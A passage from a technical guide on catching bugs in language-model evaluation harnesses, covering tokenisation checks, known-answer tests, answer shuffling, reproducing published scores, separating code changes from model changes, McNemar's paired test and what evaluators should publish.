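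This check confirms that the code reads the intended token, but not that the token was a good choice or that an activation came from the right layer.

### Tokenise the prompt and answer together and apart

```
apart    = encode(prompt) + encode(answer)
together = encode(prompt + answer)
if apart != together: print both lists
```

The researcher should stop the tokeniser from adding a start token to the answer, or every pair will differ. Testing every question and option is worthwhile because the result can depend on the answer's first character, as it does with letters and digits in Llama 3.1.

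If moving the trailing space into the answer doesn't fix a mismatch, another option is "token healing", which Biderman and colleagues mention. It removes the prompt's last token and has the model generate a replacement, allowing only tokens that begin with the removed text.

If the lists match, the boundary between prompt and answer is safe. The rest of the prompt may still contain errors that appear in both lists, such as a duplicated start token or an option label fused with a bracket.

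### Add up the probability of the accepted answers

```
ids   = the distinct token IDs of all accepted answers
total = the sum of softmax(row)[t] for every t in ids
```

The harness should save the total probability of the listed answers for every question. Suppose the median total is 0.97 in one run and 0.41 in the next (invented values). Something has changed in the prompt, the token position or the way the model writes its answer. Accuracy may hardly have moved, because the harness compares only the listed answers. Printing the most probable tokens for the questions with the lowest totals usually shows what changed. The missing probability may have gone to a lowercase letter, a line break or the first word of a sentence.

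No single threshold for the total probability on the answer options separates correct code from faulty code. The total can be low even when the code is correct, because a model without chat training may be likely to begin with "The" when the prompt contains no solved examples. Comparing the same model's totals across runs is more informative. Even when the total is high, the score could be wrong because the code has the wrong answer key.

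### Compare the final prompts as token lists

Two runs that should use the same prompt may differ after someone updates the harness or a chat template.

```
a = token IDs for question q in the old run
b = token IDs for question q in the new run
i = the first position where a and b differ
print the tokens around i in both lists
```

Comparing the prompts as ordinary text is less reliable than comparing their token IDs, because many programs hide special tokens when they turn IDs back into text. If the two models have different tokenisers, the lists of IDs will differ even when the text is the same, so the researcher has to compare the text with every special token visible. Temperature, length limits and stop symbols aren't part of the prompt and must be compared separately.

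A researcher using a commercial service sees only the messages sent, because the service applies the chat template itself. Epoch AI warns that companies that forward requests to many model providers add another layer of software, which may have its own bugs.

Identical lists rule out the prompt as the cause of a difference between the runs. They can't reveal a fault that both prompts share.

### Test the code with known answers

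A fake model is a short function that returns prepared text in place of a real model's output, so the researcher can work out the correct score in advance. For a test with 1,000 questions:

| What the fake model returns | Correct score |
|---|---|
| The reference answer to every question | 100% |
| "A" every time | The share of questions whose answer is A |
| Nothing, or an error message | 0% |
| Two correct answers and 998 blanks | 0.2% |
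| Correct answers in the form a real model would write | 100% |

The last row matters most, because a prepared answer of just "10" would not have exposed DROP's number-matching fault. Prepared answers should therefore include extra text, decimals, rounded numbers and a colon in the middle of the working. They must also be run through the stopping rule, which caused errors on both GSM8K and DROP.

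For log-likelihood scoring, the fake model returns logits that favour the correct letter in row n−1 and a wrong letter in every other row. A harness that reads a neighbouring row scores 0.

Formulas can also supply known answers. Multiplying ROME's updated matrix by the averaged key would have exposed the mismatch in the released code, and adding up the probabilities of all possible next words would have exposed the error in reading research. Running METR's curve-fitting program on simulated results from a model with a known time horizon would have shown whether it recovered the right slope. An identity patch serves the same purpose in activation patching.

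These tests cover only the cases the researcher thought of, and real models produce formats that nobody expected.

### Shuffle the answers

The opposite test pairs each question with the wrong answer. The researcher shuffles the reference answers among the questions before the code builds any prompts, then runs the real model again. The score should fall to the level of guessing. If it stays high, the prompt may contain the answer, or the parser may be marking wrong responses as correct. For example, a parser that accepts the right option anywhere in the text would mark a response correct if it discussed all four options.

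The score expected from guessing depends on how often the model chooses each option and how often that option is correct. It is the product of these two shares, summed over the options. For example, if A is correct for 40% of the questions and each of the other three options for 20%, a model that answers A 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time has an expected guessing score of 0.7 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 34%, rather than 25%.

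The usual scoring in knowledge editing would probably fail this test, because even an unedited model would get partial credit for randomly assigned answers.

To check a probe, the researcher shuffles the true and false labels before training. The AUC on held-out items should then be close to 0.5. A much higher value suggests that some test items were also in the training data, since a probe with thousands of weights can memorise random labels. However, shuffling also breaks any link between the label and the prompt template. A probe that had learned to detect the template would fall to 0.5 as well, so this test can't detect that shortcut.

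### Reproduce one published score

The next step is to run the full evaluation on a model with a reliable published score. Epoch AI says this is laborious and expensive for open models, because evaluators have to keep trying hosting companies until one reproduces a known score. The developer's own service can serve as a reference, but its data security is often weaker, which is a problem for private questions.

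The way the model is accessed has to match too. Epoch AI reports that the developer MiniMax found a 23-point difference on the agent benchmark tau-bench between two ways of calling its model. Failed requests also need to be counted separately from wrong answers. When Epoch AI compared hosting companies, it scored requests that still failed after several attempts as wrong answers, but for its public results it normally resolves all errors first.

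A matching score is stronger evidence on a larger benchmark. A fault that lowers the score by 2 points could easily go unnoticed on GPQA-Diamond, but probably not on MMLU, where the 14,042 questions reduce the standard error to about 0.4 points.

A match on one model may not hold for another. When Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two evaluation programs on AIME 2024, R1-Distill-1.5B scored the same under both, but S1.1-7B's scores differed by 4.5 points. That gap is four answers out of 90 (three runs of 30 problems), so it could be due to chance. Still, it makes sense to reproduce a second score from a model that writes its answers differently.

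The published score may itself be wrong, as many starting scores in reinforcement-learning papers probably were. Two errors can also cancel out and produce the expected number.

### Run both models under both versions of the code

Suppose a team publishes a score of 62.0 for its old model. A year later it reports 65.3 for a new model, after updating its evaluation code, and announces a gain of 3.3 points. Running each model under each version of the code gives these invented results:

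| | Old code | New code | Change due to the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 62.0 | 65.1 | +3.1 |
| New model | 62.4 | 65.3 | +2.9 |
| Change due to the model | +0.4 | +0.2 | |

The reported gain of 3.3 points compares the top-left score with the bottom-right one, so it includes both the model change and the code change. The model accounts for only 0.4 points and the code for 2.9, or 0.2 and 3.1, depending on which change comes first. Neither split is more correct, so the team should report both.

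The team needs only three of the four scores to detect the problem. If the old model is no longer available, the team can run the new model under the old code and get 62.4, a gain of 0.4. If the old code is lost, it can run the old model under the new code and get a gain of 0.2.

The two estimates can also be far apart, as they were for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Smaug on GSM8K with and without the colon rule. Averaging them would then be misleading, and the researcher has to decide which version of the code measures the ability in question.

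Researchers can compare two parts of the code in the same way. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, varied whether the model saw the answer options and how the code matched its answer to an option. When the options were hidden and the code matched answers by meaning, changing the order of the options never changed the choice. The code matched the same text every time, which guaranteed this result, so it isn't evidence that the model is stable.

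A fault in both versions of the code affects all four scores, so the differences between the scores can look reasonable even though every score is wrong.

### When saved outputs are enough

Filling in the table doesn't always require rerunning a model. A new parser can be applied to the saved outputs, which gives exactly the score they would have received and avoids the random variation of a new run. Changing the prompt does require a new run, because a different prompt would have produced different text.

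| Change in the code | Are saved outputs enough? |
|---|---|
| Parser, or the model that judges answers | Yes |
| Weighting of subjects, or treatment of blank answers | Yes |
| Correction for answer length | Yes, with each option's log-probability and length |
| Additional answer variants | Only if the harness saved their probabilities |
| Earlier stopping | Yes, by cutting the saved text |
| Later stopping | No |
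| Prompt template, worked examples or tokenisation of the prompt | No |
| Token position for a probe | Only if the code saved activations at that position |

The two rows on stopping show why Hugging Face could cut its saved DROP outputs at the first line break but could not recover the missing decimals.

Prompts and parsers often change together. If a new prompt asks for the answer in a box and the new parser extracts only boxed answers, the old outputs will score close to zero under the new parser. The researcher should treat the two changes as one and rerun the model with the new prompt.

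### Test whether the difference could be chance

Small gains like 0.2 or 0.4 points may be due to the particular questions in the benchmark. McNemar's test (1947) checks this when two runs use the same questions. It compares the number of questions that changed from wrong to right (fixes) with the number that changed from right to wrong (breaks), and ignores the rest.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a small example. Two methods answer 20 questions. The new method fixes eight of the old method's errors and breaks one correct answer, and they agree on the other 11. If a fix and a break were equally likely, as in tossing a coin nine times, the probability of a split at least as uneven as eight to one in either direction would be:

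p = 2 × (9 + 1) / 2⁹ = 0.039

Researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below 0.05. For larger counts, McNemar's original version uses an approximation:

χ² = (fixes − breaks)² / (fixes + breaks)

Values above 3.84 correspond to p below 0.05.

The paired test is more sensitive than comparing two separate error bars, because both runs use the same easy and hard questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two models both score around 50% and disagree on 10% of 10,000 questions. The standard error of the difference is 0.71 points if the scores are treated as independent, but 0.32 if they are paired. The paper also reports using the paired test to detect a loss of 0.79 points in a compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, with a p-value of about 0.00002. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*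 (2026) reports that, for 40 pairs of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than the unpaired formula.

A paired test can't make up for a very small benchmark. On AIME's 30 problems, a single run of a new model would have to gain 20 points, fixing six answers and breaking none, to reach significance in a two-sided test. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) leaves its smaller benchmarks out of the test for this reason.

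Running many tests can produce false positives. At a threshold of 0.05, 36 comparisons with no real differences would give nearly two significant results on average. *A, B, C, or Stable?* makes 36 comparisons per benchmark and applies the Holm correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/36, the next below 0.05/35, and so on.

McNemar's test also treats the questions as independent, so it can overstate the evidence when answers to several questions about the same passage change together. It works only for answers scored as right or wrong. For other measures, such as a logit difference, researchers can resample the questions many times and recalculate the difference between the two runs each time.

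### A significant difference can still come from the code

Here are invented counts for the scores of 62.0 to 65.3 above, assuming 10,000 questions:

| Comparison | Fixes | Breaks | χ² | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new model, both with the old code | 340 | 300 | 2.5 | 0.11 |
| Old and new model, both with the new code | 320 | 300 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Old and new code, both with the old model | 560 | 250 | 119 | below 0.001 |
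| Reported gain (both changed) | 830 | 500 | 82 | below 0.001 |

The reported gain is highly significant, but neither fair comparison of the models gives a highly significant difference. McNemar's test can rule out chance as the explanation for a difference, but it can't identify the cause. A change in the code affects the same questions every time, so it can produce a tiny p-value even when the model hasn't changed.

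*Mind the Gap* compares MMLU scores for the same model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, with and without the space attached to the answer letter. Attaching it raised the score by only 0.29 points, or about 41 questions, but the difference was significant under McNemar's test.

Some answers also change even when nobody has altered the model or the evaluation code. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results. Kübler and colleagues point out that a model's answers can therefore depend on the hardware and on which other requests it processes at the same time, even at temperature 0. They criticise an earlier proposal to measure damage to a model by the number of changed answers alone. Running the same model twice with the same code shows how many changes to expect.

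### Read the questions whose result changed

The questions whose scores changed between the two runs are the best place to look for the cause. For each one, the researcher needs the final prompt, the full output, the extracted answer and the score from both runs. If the outputs are identical, the cause is in the parser or the grader. If both the prompts and the outputs differ, the template is the likely cause. Patterns across questions also help. For example, if the questions that went from right to wrong are mostly the longest ones, this suggests that the code is cutting off the prompt.

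The 1,330 changed questions in the invented example are too many to read, but a random sample of 50 fixes and 50 breaks should reveal any common fault.

An error that affects both runs usually gives a question the same result in each. The sample should therefore include some questions that both runs got wrong and some that both got right. Anyone who read GPT-5.4's "correct" answers on SecEval, for example, would have noticed that they were error messages.

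Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions whose results are unlikely to change between two versions of a model, because running them takes compute without helping to detect a loss of accuracy. They cut MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by almost half this way while keeping most of the questions whose results did change. This is sensible for routine comparisons, but someone looking for measurement errors should run the full set at least once.

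### Repeat the comparison with several templates

A researcher who uses only one template can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's ability or its trouble with the format. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 26.5% on the easier part of ARC when it had to choose a letter, and 72.4% when Biderman and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer texts. They note that if the lettered format had been standard when the model came out, researchers might have wasted a great deal of work looking for a problem in its training data.

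Testing several templates also shows whether a difference persists when the format changes. *Mind the Gap* repeated its comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with options in brackets, with options before the question and with five random orders of the options, among other changes. Attaching the space to the letter raised accuracy in every template that used letters, by 1.4 to 3.5 points on average. This effect was larger than that of changing the labels or their order, but putting the options before the question lowered accuracy by 16 to 17 points. The paper's claim that the space has a larger effect than other changes to the prompt therefore does not hold for all of them.

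If a new model beats an old one under only one template, the gain may come from learning that format. Biderman and colleagues report that some people deliberately trained their models to match the Open LLM Leaderboard's format, including the separators in particular versions of the harness.

Using more templates won't expose a fault in code they all share. If the parser can't read negative numbers, it will mark correct negative answers wrong under every template.

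### What to publish

Other researchers can run most of these checks only if they have the necessary files. Biderman and colleagues ask researchers to share their exact evaluation code where possible, and otherwise the full prompts, the generation settings, the rules for extracting answers and an account of how much prompt tuning each model received. They consider prompts necessary but not sufficient. They also advise against describing a method only by citing an earlier paper, since that paper may cite another or leave out the details.

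Readers need to know the harness's version as well as its name, because "MMLU" meant different things in different versions of the same program. A configuration file with a version number solves most of this problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues go further and publish their prompts, model outputs and code, with the code in a container, a package that includes the other software it needs to run.

Per-question outputs are the most useful data to publish and the most often missing. They let anyone apply a new parser, run McNemar's test or read the questions whose results changed. For log-likelihood scoring, the file should include the probability of every accepted answer and the sum of those probabilities. If the questions are private, a developer can still publish an anonymous ID and a result for each question, which is enough for a paired test.

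Researchers also need to state what variation their error bars measure. The LM Evaluation Harness estimates how much a score would vary with a different set of questions, not how much it would vary if the model answered the same questions again.

Interpretability papers should state the token position, the layer, the full prompt template and how padding was handled. For activation patching, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest a table with one row for each experiment and one column for each metric, so that readers can see where the metrics give different results.

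Official guidance is still at an early stage. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, asked for comments on a draft guide until March 2026 and said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover the interpretation of results.

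### Which check exposes which fault

| Check | Faults it exposes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Print the tokens read | Padding, shifted offsets, the wrong occurrence of a word | Probes that read padding |
| Tokenise together and apart | Doubled or separated spaces | LLaMA-based models on ARC |
| Add up answer probabilities | Missing variants, the wrong row | Reading only the bare letter |
| Compare prompts as token lists | Changed separators, duplicated start tokens, different system messages | Qwen2.5-Math's starting scores |
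| Use known answers | Faulty stopping rules, parsers, graders and formulas | GSM8K's colon, DROP's numbers, ROME's keys |
| Shuffle the answers | Leaked answers, credit for supplied tokens | Teacher forcing in knowledge editing |
| Reproduce a published score | Different methods under the same name | LLaMA-65B on MMLU |
| Run both models under both versions | Gains that come from the code | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on different harnesses |
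| Apply a paired test | Differences that chance could explain | Small gains on AIME |
| Read changed questions | Truncated answers, rejected correct answers | Smaug on GSM8K |
| Use several templates | Gains that depend on the format | Methods for choosing worked examples |
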